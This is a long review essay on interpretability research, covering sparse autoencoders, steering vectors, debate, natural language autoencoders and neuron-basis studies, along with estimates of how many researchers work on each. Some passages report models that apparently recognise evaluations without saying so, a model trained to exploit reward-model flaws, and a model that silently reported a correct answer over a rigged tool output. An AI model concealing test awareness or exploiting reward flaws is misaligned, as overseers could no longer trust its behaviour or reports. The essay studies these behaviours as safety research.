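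Beating random vectors is a fairly weak test. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) found that a vector meant to make a model less sycophantic had a larger effect than all 320 of their random directions. They built 320 more directions from the same examples as the vector, but with the positive and negative labels swapped at random. Four of these had a larger effect than the real vector, so it failed their strict statistical threshold. This stricter control is imperfect too, because all four pointed in nearly the same direction as the real vector. Still, Anthropic's ten random features mainly show that not every strong push makes Sonnet 4.5 misbehave, and they can't show that the effective vectors specifically represent awareness of being tested.

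A prompt would be another useful baseline. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes experiments on a model built to produce a particular marker when it seemed to be under evaluation. Adding a line to the system prompt saying that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker close to zero, and steering vectors reduced it less. An ordinary model might not believe such a line, which is one reason to want a method that doesn't depend on the model believing it.

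Models' awareness that they are being tested is becoming a more important problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model talked about being tested so often. When Anthropic assessed the later Claude Sonnet 5, it found more of this awareness than in earlier models, though so far with only modest effects on behaviour.

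Steering can be good enough for an audit even if it is unreliable, because an auditor learns something if it exposes hidden behaviour even occasionally. A product that depends on steering needs it to work on nearly every request. Researchers can also predict to some extent when steering will work. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), it is more reliable when examples of the two opposite behaviours are clearly separated in the model's activity, and when the differences between individual pairs of examples point in similar directions.

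SAEs didn't have an obvious advantage over the simpler vectors here. In a second set of experiments, another model ran longer conversations with Sonnet 4.5, and two vectors stood out for increasing several kinds of concerning behaviour. One was an SAE feature and the other was made from the two sentences about fictional and real scenarios.

RLHF took nearly five years to get from games and simulated robots to models that follow instructions in general. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) was probably the first serious test on language. People preferred its models' summaries to those from much larger models that had only learned to imitate human examples. In July 2023, Casper, Davies and colleagues catalogued RLHF's weaknesses in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They thought better techniques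 could fix some of these but not others, such as people's inability to reliably judge work that is too difficult for them. RLHF therefore succeeded in making current models more useful and better behaved, but this didn't show that it could align systems whose work people can't evaluate.

### A method still undecided

Debate is meant to help with that limitation. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two models argue for different answers in front of a human judge who knows less than they do. They hoped that defending a lie would be harder than exposing one, so that honest arguments would usually win. In their own very simple experiment, two agents took turns revealing parts of an image of a handwritten digit to a classifier that could see only six pixels, and this raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

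In the earliest tests with people, reading one round of human-written arguments for opposing answers didn't help them answer hard comprehension questions (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). In the first large experiment with capable language models, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), models argued about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help, and weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%.

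But in this experiment the debaters had the story and the judges didn't. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but on the other tasks it had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone. Those other tasks are closer to debate's intended use, since a future system's advantage may lie more in better reasoning than in access to a document. Six years after debate was proposed, the results were promising for tasks where debaters had extra information, but still inconclusive for the tasks that matter more.

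### What made some tests faster

The comparison gives little support to the idea that methods get a faster answer when more people work on them. SAEs drew perhaps a hundred researchers. Probably far fewer worked on CCS, steering or fact editing at the time of their first tests, each of which had four to seven authors. Yet all four methods got their first serious test after 11 or 12 months. RLHF had the backing of a well-funded company and still took more than three times as long.

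SAEs were harder to test, though, so they might have taken longer than the other methods if fewer researchers had worked on them. Having more researchers may also help more with later questions than with the first one. Within 17 months, researchers had compared SAEs with simpler methods on detection, steering and removing knowledge. They took just as long to compare steering with prompting alone, and three years to evaluate fact editing realistically.

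The differences fit better with how easily researchers could run a decisive experiment. They first tested CCS, fact editing and steering on existing models, with little or no new human data. RLHF on language needed good language models and many hours of paid human judgement. Debate needed models that could argue well, which barely existed before 2022. But that delay was partly a choice, because people could have written the arguments themselves in 2018, as they did in the 2022 study.

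An experiment that needs few resources still depends on someone thinking of it and wanting to run it. The comparison of CCS with principal component analysis needed only results that Burns and colleagues had already published, but five months passed before Emmons made it. Yang and colleagues built their test of fact editing from three existing collections of questions and a standard evaluation procedure, and most of these components were available long before 2025.

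Methods can also be confirmed or ruled out sooner when their supporters make a precise claim. Supporters of CCS argued that few other features would satisfy its objective, which a short proof could refute. The claim behind locating facts implied a correlation that Hase and colleagues could measure. The hope that SAEs would find a model's true concepts didn't imply a specific result that critics could check. This may explain more of the SAE delay than the cost of training them.

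Six methods are too few to separate these explanations, and three of them could be checked with the same kind of test, which takes few resources. The similar delays of about a year might also partly reflect how long it takes to notice a paper, run experiments and write them up. Mainstream machine learning offers a larger sample, with better-funded tests. The more serious problem is that all six methods became well known. A method that nobody took up has no first test to count, and may never get one, however few resources it would take. A method may therefore need some popularity to attract a critic at all, even if a hundred people taking it up don't attract one much sooner than ten would.

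## The tools, data and trained people that booms left behind

When researchers turned away from SAEs in 2025, they kept the software, trained models and skills they had developed. Some of the tools have been useful for newer methods, while others are useful only to people who want an SAE.

### Software and data

Neuronpedia is the clearest success among the tools. It launched in 2023 as a crowdsourcing game and reference site for explaining individual neurons, and later moved to SAE features. Visitors can see which text activates a feature, or turn the feature up while the model writes. The site's blog, *The Residual Stream*, describes how it has broadened since then. Neuronpedia made its code public in March 2025. In June 2026 it added a browser for over 36,000 attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words, and in July it added the Jacobian lens.

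The Jacobian lens translates a middle layer's activity into words without using a learned dictionary. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. Researchers average these tables over many positions in many texts to get a fixed translation. Neuronpedia gives the example of asking how many legs the animal that spins webs has. A model can answer without writing "spider", and the lens is meant to reveal that hidden step. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts the activity into clusters and mostly discards those that give poor readings. They put their demo on Neuronpedia too, which now gives researchers a ready-made place to show new methods.

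TransformerLens gives researchers a consistent way to read and overwrite the internal activity of many different models. Nanda wrote it in 2022, before the SAE boom, so at most some of its later development came from the boom. Dumas (2025) writes in *nnterp* that someone has to adapt TransformerLens by hand to each new model architecture, and that the adapted copy can produce slightly different numbers from the original model. Dumas's replacement offers a similar interface but runs the original model. Research software can evidently lose much of its value within a few years, even if the idea behind it survives.

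SAELens, a library for training and loading SAEs, has been used less outside SAE research. Google recommends it for loading its newest SAEs, and the updates Neuronpedia listed in January 2026 were for new SAE designs and for training SAEs on synthetic data. SAEBench, the standard set of measures for comparing designs, is also specialised, and Chanin's audit found several of its measures unreliable. Its most durable part is probably the 113 detection datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues, which anyone can use to test an ordinary probe.

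RLHF left behind open datasets and training libraries. For OpenAssistant, volunteers wrote and ranked conversations so that anyone could train an assistant on human preferences. When Google DeepMind's team adapted its newer SAEs to chat models, it took user prompts from OpenAssistant and from a collection of a million chatbot conversations, but didn't use OpenAssistant's rankings. Hugging Face's TRL library, which many people first used for RLHF, now also trains models on rewards that a program calculates, such as whether an answer to a maths problem is correct. TRL is used much more widely than any SAE library. But companies wanted chatbots, and they would probably have paid for a lot of this work whatever alignment researchers did.

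### What Gemma Scope cost

SAEs take far more computing power than probes or steering vectors, and few researchers outside companies could afford to train a full set. Google DeepMind therefore trained one and gave it away. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 400 SAEs covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models and a few layers of a third. The release includes over 2,000 SAEs when versions with different levels of sparsity are counted separately.

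Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the project used about as much computing power as training GPT-3. That estimate is probably too high unless it includes trial runs, since Lieberum and colleagues put the figure at "over 20%" of GPT-3's. The 20 petabytes of storage held recordings of the models' activity. Recording 8 billion tokens (words or parts of words) at one place in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model took about 100 terabytes, and the team kept the recordings because regenerating them for every new SAE would have cost more. Nanda called the total "kind of boring by today's standards", though it was very large for interpretability research.

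In December 2025, nine months after cutting back its research on SAEs, the Google DeepMind team released *Gemma Scope 2*, a larger successor to *Gemma Scope*. It takes up about 110 petabytes of storage, roughly five times as much as the first (Google DeepMind, 2025), and covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models. The team adapted the original training code and kept most of the original procedure (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), so the first project saved some of the effort on the second.

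Google DeepMind credits the first Gemma Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), with enabling research on hallucinations, on secrets stored in models and on training safer models. This is the developer's own list, and it doesn't show that the research needed SAEs. Nanda told 80,000 Hours about a project in which researchers trained a model to give hints about a secret word without revealing it. SAEs recovered the word a decent fraction of the time, but so did methods that don't use the model's internals.

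### Methods that grew out of SAEs

The more important product of the boom may be the methods that researchers developed from SAEs. Like an SAE, each is trained to pass information through a bottleneck while losing as little of it as possible. In the table, MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, the part of each layer that processes the activity at one position in the text.

| Method | Starts from | Bottleneck | Has to reproduce |
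|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | A layer's activity | A few active dictionary items | The same activity |
| Transcoder | The input to one layer's MLP | A few active features | That MLP's output |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The inputs to the MLPs in every layer | A few active features per layer | The outputs of all the MLPs |
| Natural language autoencoder | A layer's activity | A short text | The same activity |

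Transcoders are direct descendants. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, describe them as a variant of SAEs that differs only in the training objective:

L = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here x is the MLP's input, TC(x) is the transcoder's output, z is the list of feature strengths, and λ sets how strongly training favours sparsity. An SAE's objective would have x in place of MLP(x).

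Transcoders make it easier to trace how one feature causes another. If a researcher puts one SAE before an MLP and another after it, the link between their features runs through a huge number of neurons and varies with the input. The researcher might find that a feature for Polish surnames triggers a later feature on one prompt, without learning whether it does so in general. With transcoders, the earlier feature's direct contribution to the later one is its own strength times a number that depends only on the transcoders' weights. If that number is 0.6, a feature active at strength 2 contributes 1.2, regardless of the rest of the text. Transcoder features also seemed no harder to interpret than SAE features. When Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 features of each kind without knowing which was which, they could interpret 41 from the transcoder and 38 from the SAE.

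Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built on this to produce attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another as a model responds to a particular prompt. They write that their core logic is "essentially the same" as that of Dunefsky and colleagues. Their team included Bricken and Templeton, who were listed first and second on *Towards Monosemanticity*, and Cunningham, who was the lead author on the other early SAE paper. In one example, the model completes the acronym of a made-up "National Digital Analytics Group" after seeing its first letter. The graph has separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", each promoting that word's initial. Anthropic used the same method to find that a model plans its rhymes in advance.

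These graphs describe a replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder replaces the original MLPs. In a small 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on only half of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the missing activity back for each prompt they study, then change features in the original model to check whether the graph predicts the effects. The measured effects mostly match the predictions.

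Other groups took up the method quickly. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, 2025) presents an open library for making the graphs, tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Users had generated almost 5,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by June 2025. That August, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues published replications and extensions with researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) applies the approach to models of biological cells, so at least one product of the SAE boom has found a use outside language models.

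### Natural language autoencoders

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) draw on a more varied mix of earlier work. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model being studied. The first copy receives the activations at one position and writes a description of under 500 tokens. The second receives only this description and tries to reconstruct the activations. Reinforcement learning rewards the first copy when the reconstruction is close to the original, while ordinary training improves the second.

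The quality score is 1 − E/V, where E is the average squared error and V is the error from always guessing the average activity. An NLA whose error is 30% of V scores 0.7, and the ones in the paper scored between 0.6 and 0.8. The score doesn't measure whether a description is true or even readable. In early experiments, some descriptions became garbled while the score went up. The researchers now begin by training both copies on summaries written by another model, and penalise the first copy for drifting too far from where it started.

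SAEs probably contributed more to NLAs through the people involved than through the technique. Five of the NLA authors had also worked on *Circuit Tracing*. Like SAEs, NLAs don't need a researcher to name a concept in advance. But they have no dictionary or sparsity penalty, and they draw on a separate line of research that trains language models to describe internal activity. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar design in 2023, and that Chalnev independently arrived at a closely related method. NLA training resembles RLHF at least as much as it resembles SAE training, since RLHF also combines reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift.

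Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version had answered an English prompt in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the prompt gave any plausible cue, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They found examples with prompts translated into English and responses left in the original language. In another test, the researchers rigged a tool for running code so that it returned 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out the answer. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, an older method that descends directly from SAEs, and the graph supported it.

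The team also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without writing so. They flagged a transcript if the NLA's description at any of 50 randomly chosen tokens mentioned a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, they flagged more than 5% of transcripts, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own writing. They treated 4% as the background rate because they had flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from real coding sessions. Such a small sample is compatible with a background rate as high as about 14%, so results just above 5% may not mean much. Better evidence is that the flagged share tended to fall when the researchers rewrote prompts to be more realistic, and rose when they steered the model toward thinking it was in a test.

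SAEs did worse than an NLA in a direct comparison, where AI agents investigated a model that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in reward models. Agents with an NLA could work out the cause of the model's behaviour without seeing the training data, but SAEs didn't reliably help in any version of the task. The comparison somewhat favours the NLA, because it starts as a copy of the suspect model, which had already learned about those flaws from its training data, while the SAE had to learn its dictionary from generic text.

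NLAs also have serious limitations. They often make false claims about the text the model is reading, so the researchers trust general themes more than details. Most of the training for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Reading a transcript is also slow because the NLA writes up to 500 tokens about each token it examines. SAEs and probes remain more practical for monitoring large amounts of text.

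This is one reason SAEs are still in use. According to Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic uses SAE features to investigate worrying transcripts, to monitor others for the same behaviour and to build attribution graphs. But a single transcript can produce millions of feature activations, many of them related to grammar or particular words. Der and colleagues tried averaging the activity over each turn of a conversation before training an SAE. An AI judge rated the resulting features as describing a turn more completely 77% of the time, but they were less useful for telling one turn from another (74% against 95%).

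### Where the people went

Skills carry over to other work more easily than trained SAEs do. After leading one of the two SAE papers that started the boom, Cunningham worked on circuit tracing at Anthropic and then, as Nanda told 80,000 Hours, showed that probes on the company's most capable models can detect requests for help with bioweapons or cybercrime. Kantamneni went from testing SAEs against ordinary probes to co-leading the work on NLAs. Knowing how to record a model's activity, design a control and distrust an attractive example is useful with almost any method, though knowing how to tune a sparsity penalty is much less useful elsewhere.

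Fellowship programmes trained many of the newcomers. A 2025 advertisement on Neuronpedia for Nanda's group at MATS says many of its past scholars had no previous experience. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the circuit-tracing library at Anthropic's fellowship programme, with Ameisen and Lindsey as mentors. Kit Fraser-Taliente invented the original version of NLAs as a fellow there, and Kola Ayonrinde led the work on the improved Jacobian lens.

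These are the fellows whose projects succeeded, and people who left the field are much less visible. Programmes also admit applicants who already want to work on safety, some of whom might have entered alignment anyway, and former fellows with safety jobs are probably more likely to answer a career survey. So even if a very high share of alumni still worked on safety, that would be weak evidence that a programme made the difference, and weaker evidence that SAEs did.

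### What another boom would have left

If the same hundred or so people had spent 2024 on probes and steering instead of SAEs, they would still have needed software for reading a model's activity, somewhere to display their results and experienced people to teach newcomers. Neuronpedia would probably still exist, since it didn't start with SAEs, and people would have learned most of the same general research skills. The field might also have more labelled datasets, since probes need them.

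If the field had worked on probes instead of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), it would probably not have Gemma Scope, and transcoders would have taken longer to appear, because work on probes doesn't require a dictionary of features. Transcoders and attribution graphs are therefore the best candidates for lasting value specific to SAE research. Ameisen and colleagues say that attribution graphs built from ordinary neurons would still give useful insights, although they found that cross-layer transcoders made the graphs simpler and easier to interpret. NLAs would probably have appeared eventually, because several people had the idea independently.

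Building these products also did not require as many researchers as a boom attracts. Three people wrote the transcoder paper and six wrote the Gemma Scope 2 paper, though both teams benefited from a wider community that found flaws, suggested designs and used the results.

Researchers may also stay with a method for longer than its results justify because its tools are free. Someone who wants to study a Gemma 3 model can download SAEs for every layer in minutes, whereas a good probe requires someone to build a dataset. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) relies on Gemma Scope 2 to study how training changes a model. SAEs may suit that work, since they seem to be best at finding things nobody was looking for, but they would have been the more convenient choice even if they suited it less well.

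The popularity of free SAEs can then become a reason to make more of them. McDougall and colleagues present Gemma Scope 2 as a response to a surge of recent work using SAEs, even though they say they are now less excited about basic research into new SAE designs. The first Gemma Scope probably caused part of that surge, so the surge isn't independent evidence that SAEs are useful. But the free SAEs also made the method much easier to test, and most of the critical experiments of early 2025 relied on them. McDougall and colleagues invite more comparisons with simple baselines.

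General-purpose tools create less of this problem, because a Neuronpedia user can switch from an SAE to a Jacobian lens on the same site. A dictionary that took a lot of computing power to train is harder to repurpose. Researchers could estimate how much convenience matters by comparing studies of Gemma models with studies of similar open models that have no free SAEs. If SAEs are much more common in the Gemma studies on similar research questions, availability is probably influencing the choice of method.

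## What went undone while effort was concentrated

Estimating what research the SAE boom displaced requires a rough count of who worked on what and a guess at what SAE researchers would have worked on if the method had never become popular.

### How many people worked on what

The most useful counts come from an annual list of active research programmes in AI safety, which gives a rough number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) for many of them (two people working half time make one FTE). The first list, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, came out in 2023 and opens with the point that nobody can improve how resources are allocated without knowing how they are allocated now. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* followed.

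| Research programme | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training models on feedback (RLHF and its relatives) | about 1,000 | over 1,000 | no estimate |
| Reverse-engineering models | 80 | over 100 | 100–200 |
| SAEs and similar dictionaries | not separate | 10–50 | 50–100 |
| Studying how structure forms during training | 10 | 10 or more | 10–50 |
| Matching networks to causal models | no estimate | 1–10 | 10–30 |

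These figures are guesses. The reviewers spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and two hours in 2025, and in 2024 they described themselves as non-specialists in almost everything they reviewed. The figure of 80 has a question mark after it in the original. The categories also changed from year to year, and one researcher can belong to several, so the rows don't add up to a total.

The two ranges for SAEs meet at 50, so the number of people working on them may have grown in 2025 or hardly changed, but it evidently didn't collapse when the critical experiments came out. Fifty FTEs is about half the rough estimate of a hundred people, but both could be right because many of those people were students or fellows who spent only a few months on SAEs. A hundred full-time researchers also seems too many given the size of the teams. Anthropic's interpretability team had 17 people in April 2024,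 after hiring ten in 2023, and Anthropic considered this a significant fraction of the jobs in the area (Anthropic, 2024).

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) counts people by organisation instead, and puts technical AI safety at 620 FTEs, up from about 300 in 2022. Organisations it classes under interpretability account for 122 of those FTEs, or 20%. This count is also crude because each organisation gets a single category, so all 40 people counted at Anthropic are classed under interpretability and none of the 30 at Google DeepMind are. One organisation is counted twice, and a commenter pointed out that the count leaves out many academics who work on safety without using the label.

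If the total grew 21% a year, the rate in that analysis, it would have been about 510 in 2024. Between 10 and 50 people working on SAEs would be 2% to 10% of that, or at most about 3% if we also count the thousand or more people who train models on feedback. So the boom took up a large share of interpretability research but only a small share of alignment research as a whole.

Fifty people is still far more than the smallest programmes had. In 2025, the organisations classed under AI control, which looks for ways to get useful work safely from models that might be misaligned, had 11 FTEs. Those classed under agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, had 8.

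### Displaced and additional effort

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that many people who entered the field through interpretability, perhaps Nanda included, would not otherwise have worked on safety at all. Nanda has mentored many of these people and is well placed to know, but also leads an interpretability team and so has an incentive to believe it. The 2023 review, which has less stake in the question, offers some support. It calls interpretability an excellent way into the field, with plenty of projects ready to start, but also suggests, with low confidence, that the area probably has its share of people by now.

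Suppose, for illustration, that 50 people worked full-time on sparse autoencoders for a year, and that 60% of them would otherwise have done different alignment research. The boom then displaced 30 person-years of that research. The other 20 people would not otherwise have worked on alignment. If each of these newcomers took up a tenth of an experienced researcher's time, they used another 2 person-years that could have gone to other work. The boom would then have diverted 32 person-years in total, rather than all 50.

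This calculation treats all researchers as equally productive, so it probably underestimates how much other work went undone. The newcomers were the least likely to have worked on alignment otherwise. The senior researchers who led the SAE teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind would almost certainly have worked on another alignment problem, and a year of an experienced researcher's work is worth more.

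What went undone also depends on where these people would otherwise have worked. If the 30 had spread across the rest of the field in proportion to each area's size in 2025, about 6 would have joined organisations that evaluate models, and AI control and agent foundations would have gained about one person between them. Without SAEs, the most neglected programmes would have stayed neglected unless someone had deliberately steered people towards them. More realistically, people who enjoy studying the insides of models would have found another way to do it. The most likely losses are therefore in other kinds of interpretability, most clearly the study of individual neurons.

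### Why researchers gave up on neurons

A neuron here is one hidden unit in a layer's MLP. It computes a single number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector, multiplied by that number, to the model's internal activity. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, and a researcher can read all of them without training anything.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list three reasons researchers moved away from neurons. A single neuron often fires on several unrelated inputs. Models seem to represent a concept differently from layer to layer, which makes it hard to relate neurons in different layers. And a model's knowledge of a fact seems to be spread over many neurons.

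The early measurements were discouraging as well. For *Towards Monosemanticity*, people rated the neurons of a one-layer model on a scale up to 14. The median neuron got 0, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In an OpenAI project from the same year, about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure. Both figures appear in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project.

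Superposition seemed to explain all of this, and it implied there was little point in reading neurons until something like an SAE had undone the overlap. This was a reasonable inference, but people who believed it had no reason to use neurons as a serious baseline, so they rarely found out how far behind SAEs neurons were. One of the two small negative studies of autumn 2024 hinted that neurons might not be far behind, since plain neurons beat SAE features at separating facts about geography.

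### What they found on going back

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked how many neurons it takes to account for a particular behaviour. Two of the four had led AxBench, the comparison in which SAEs did badly at steering and detection. Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. After "The parents" the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" it should do the opposite. They scored each neuron by

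(v − v′) × g

where v is its activation on one sentence, v′ is its activation on the other, and g is how much the model's preference for the right verb changes per unit of activation. A neuron that goes from 0.5 to 2 and has a g of 0.4 scores 0.6. The highest-scoring neurons form the circuit, the small part of the network that is supposed to produce the behaviour.

To check it, they set every neuron outside the circuit to its average activation over the dataset and measured the circuit's faithfulness:

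(m − m₀) / (M − m₀)

M is the intact model's preference for the right verb, m is the preference with only the circuit working normally, and m₀ is the preference with every neuron set to its average. If M is 4, m is 3.6 and m₀ is 0, the circuit is 90% faithful. They also ran the reverse test, disabling only the circuit, which should make the preference disappear.

About 200 neurons did nearly perfectly on both tests, matching SAE circuits of similar size. Neurons had looked much worse in earlier work for two reasons. First, researchers had compared SAEs with the output of an MLP, which mixes the contributions of all its neurons, instead of with the neurons' own activations. Switching to the activations made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, most of the remaining gap came from how they estimated g. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages over several steps between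 the two sentences and tends to be noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues used a newer method, RelP, which freezes the model's nonlinear operations at the values they take on a given sentence, so a single backward pass gives every neuron's contribution.

They also repeated an example that Anthropic had studied with cross-layer transcoders, in which the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The tracing identified 257 neurons, from which they chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as neurons for Texas and neurons for saying a capital. For five of the six groups, changing the activations altered the model's top answer. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. Across 50 similar questions, adjusting one neuron usually made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

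These tasks are simple, and 23 neurons chosen by hand from 257 give a tidier picture than the full circuit would. Arora and colleagues accept that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. But their criticism of earlier comparisons is strong, and it also applies to Ameisen and colleagues' finding that cross-layer transcoders gave simpler graphs than neurons did. That comparison used the most active neurons rather than those that contributed most to the answer. Nobody knows how much of the transcoders' advantage would remain if the neurons were chosen more fairly, by their contribution.

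Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that in a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, about 90% of neuron poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation, and the two sides can do different things. On this account, many neurons that appear to mix concepts began with one concept that branched into others during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

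Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and what qualifies as one job. A neuron that responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to steam engines could count as having one job or two.

Cammarata and four colleagues published more systematic measurements in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen model with a mixture-of-experts design, in which a router sends each token to a few specialised MLPs. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those MLPs raised the model's prediction error (its loss) by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons, and a second model used them to distinguish, with 95% accuracy, passages on which a neuron fired from random text.

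That second test is fairly easy because a neuron for Colorado will rarely fire on random text. Telling passages about Colorado from passages about Utah would be harder. Scores based on descriptions were also the ones that barely changed when Heap and colleagues replaced a model's weights with random numbers. A third result is better evidence because it measures the effect on the model. When the researchers disabled a neuron and put in activations simulated from its description, they repaired 73% of the damage that any such simulation could have repaired. But this covered only the neuron's strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons do have unrelated functions.

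The 92.2% figure came from one model. Within weeks, inneratom-ai (2026) checked it on 23 models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. In all four families of ordinary (dense) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token to stay within the same 2.9% limit. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number of neurons needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the models had grown so much. For the model Goodfire tested, the share was 12% after counting an MLP that Goodfire had left out and ranking all the neurons together. This is close to Goodfire's 7.8%, so the original result mostly holds up for that model but looks unusually favourable next to the others.

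A human reader can't use a list of 286,000 neurons per token, which suggests that readable neurons won't by themselves make a whole model readable. This is consistent with the circuits of 200 neurons, since 200 can be enough for one grammatical choice while the model needs vastly more to keep all its predictions intact. It doesn't bear directly on whether each neuron has one job, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether any of this applies to their unpublished architectures.

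Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, explain that neurons had looked confusing because earlier researchers had mostly studied what makes a neuron fire, not what it contributes when it does. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. In both cases, it makes the model more likely to write "John". In their samples, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

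Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on practical tasks, choosing them by reading their descriptions and outputs, without labelled examples. These neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did and helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model. They detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than a classifier trained on labels. SAEs had the same weakness. If researchers had stayed with neurons in 2023, they probably wouldn't have had better detectors than linear probes, but they could have explored models without first training dictionaries.

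### Whether the answer was available in 2023

The table shows when the main ingredients of the neuron studies became available.

| Ingredient | Available from | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 2017 | Arora and colleagues, first comparison |
| Large open models with gated MLPs | 2023 | All of the neuron studies |
| Agreement test and code from research on SAE circuits | 2024 | Arora and colleagues |
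| Automatic descriptions of Llama 3.1's neurons | 2024 | Arora and colleagues; Shone and Dunlap |
| RelP | 2025 | Arora and colleagues, second comparison |
| Jacobian lens | 2026 | Shone and Dunlap |

The narrowest finding, that neuron circuits are nearly as compact as SAE circuits, needed the least new work, and a small team could plausibly have shown it in 2023 or 2024. Using activations instead of outputs made the circuits a hundred times smaller with a method from 2017, and Bricken and colleagues had already worked with MLP activations in 2023. Anyone who had the code for SAE circuits in 2024 could have added this baseline in an afternoon or so. RelP, which closed the rest of the gap, dates from 2025 but builds on techniques that other researchers had adapted to transformers by 2022. inneratom-ai dates the first demonstration by Arora's group to November 2025, two years after *Towards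 Monosemanticity*.

The broader claim, that most neurons have a function a person can name, would have been much harder to establish. Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to form and test hypotheses about neurons, which no model in 2023 could have done reliably. Shone and Dunlap read the neurons' outputs with the Jacobian lens, which comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). That paper came from an interpretability team that had developed around work on SAEs.

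The models may have changed too. The vision network in which researchers first studied this problem had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with modern architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. In language models, Arora and colleagues suggest that gated MLPs, in which one signal controls how much of another gets through, may let a network hold more concepts without using more neurons at a time. The discouraging measurements of 2023 came from a one-layer model and older designs, so they may have been accurate but misleading about later models. Running the new circuit tests on GPT-2, which has no gated MLPs, would help settle this and take little computing power.

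The SAE boom probably delayed the circuit result by a year or two, and may have slightly accelerated the rest by producing tests, code and people. The widespread belief that neurons were unreadable held the work back, and the boom gave people a reason not to check it. A shortage of researchers had little to do with the delay, since four people wrote the paper that ended it. Arora and colleagues recommend that every new dictionary method include a comparison with neurons. If that had been normal in 2024, the teams designing new SAEs might have learned much sooner how little some SAEs gained over reading the model directly.

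### Probes, weights and real incidents

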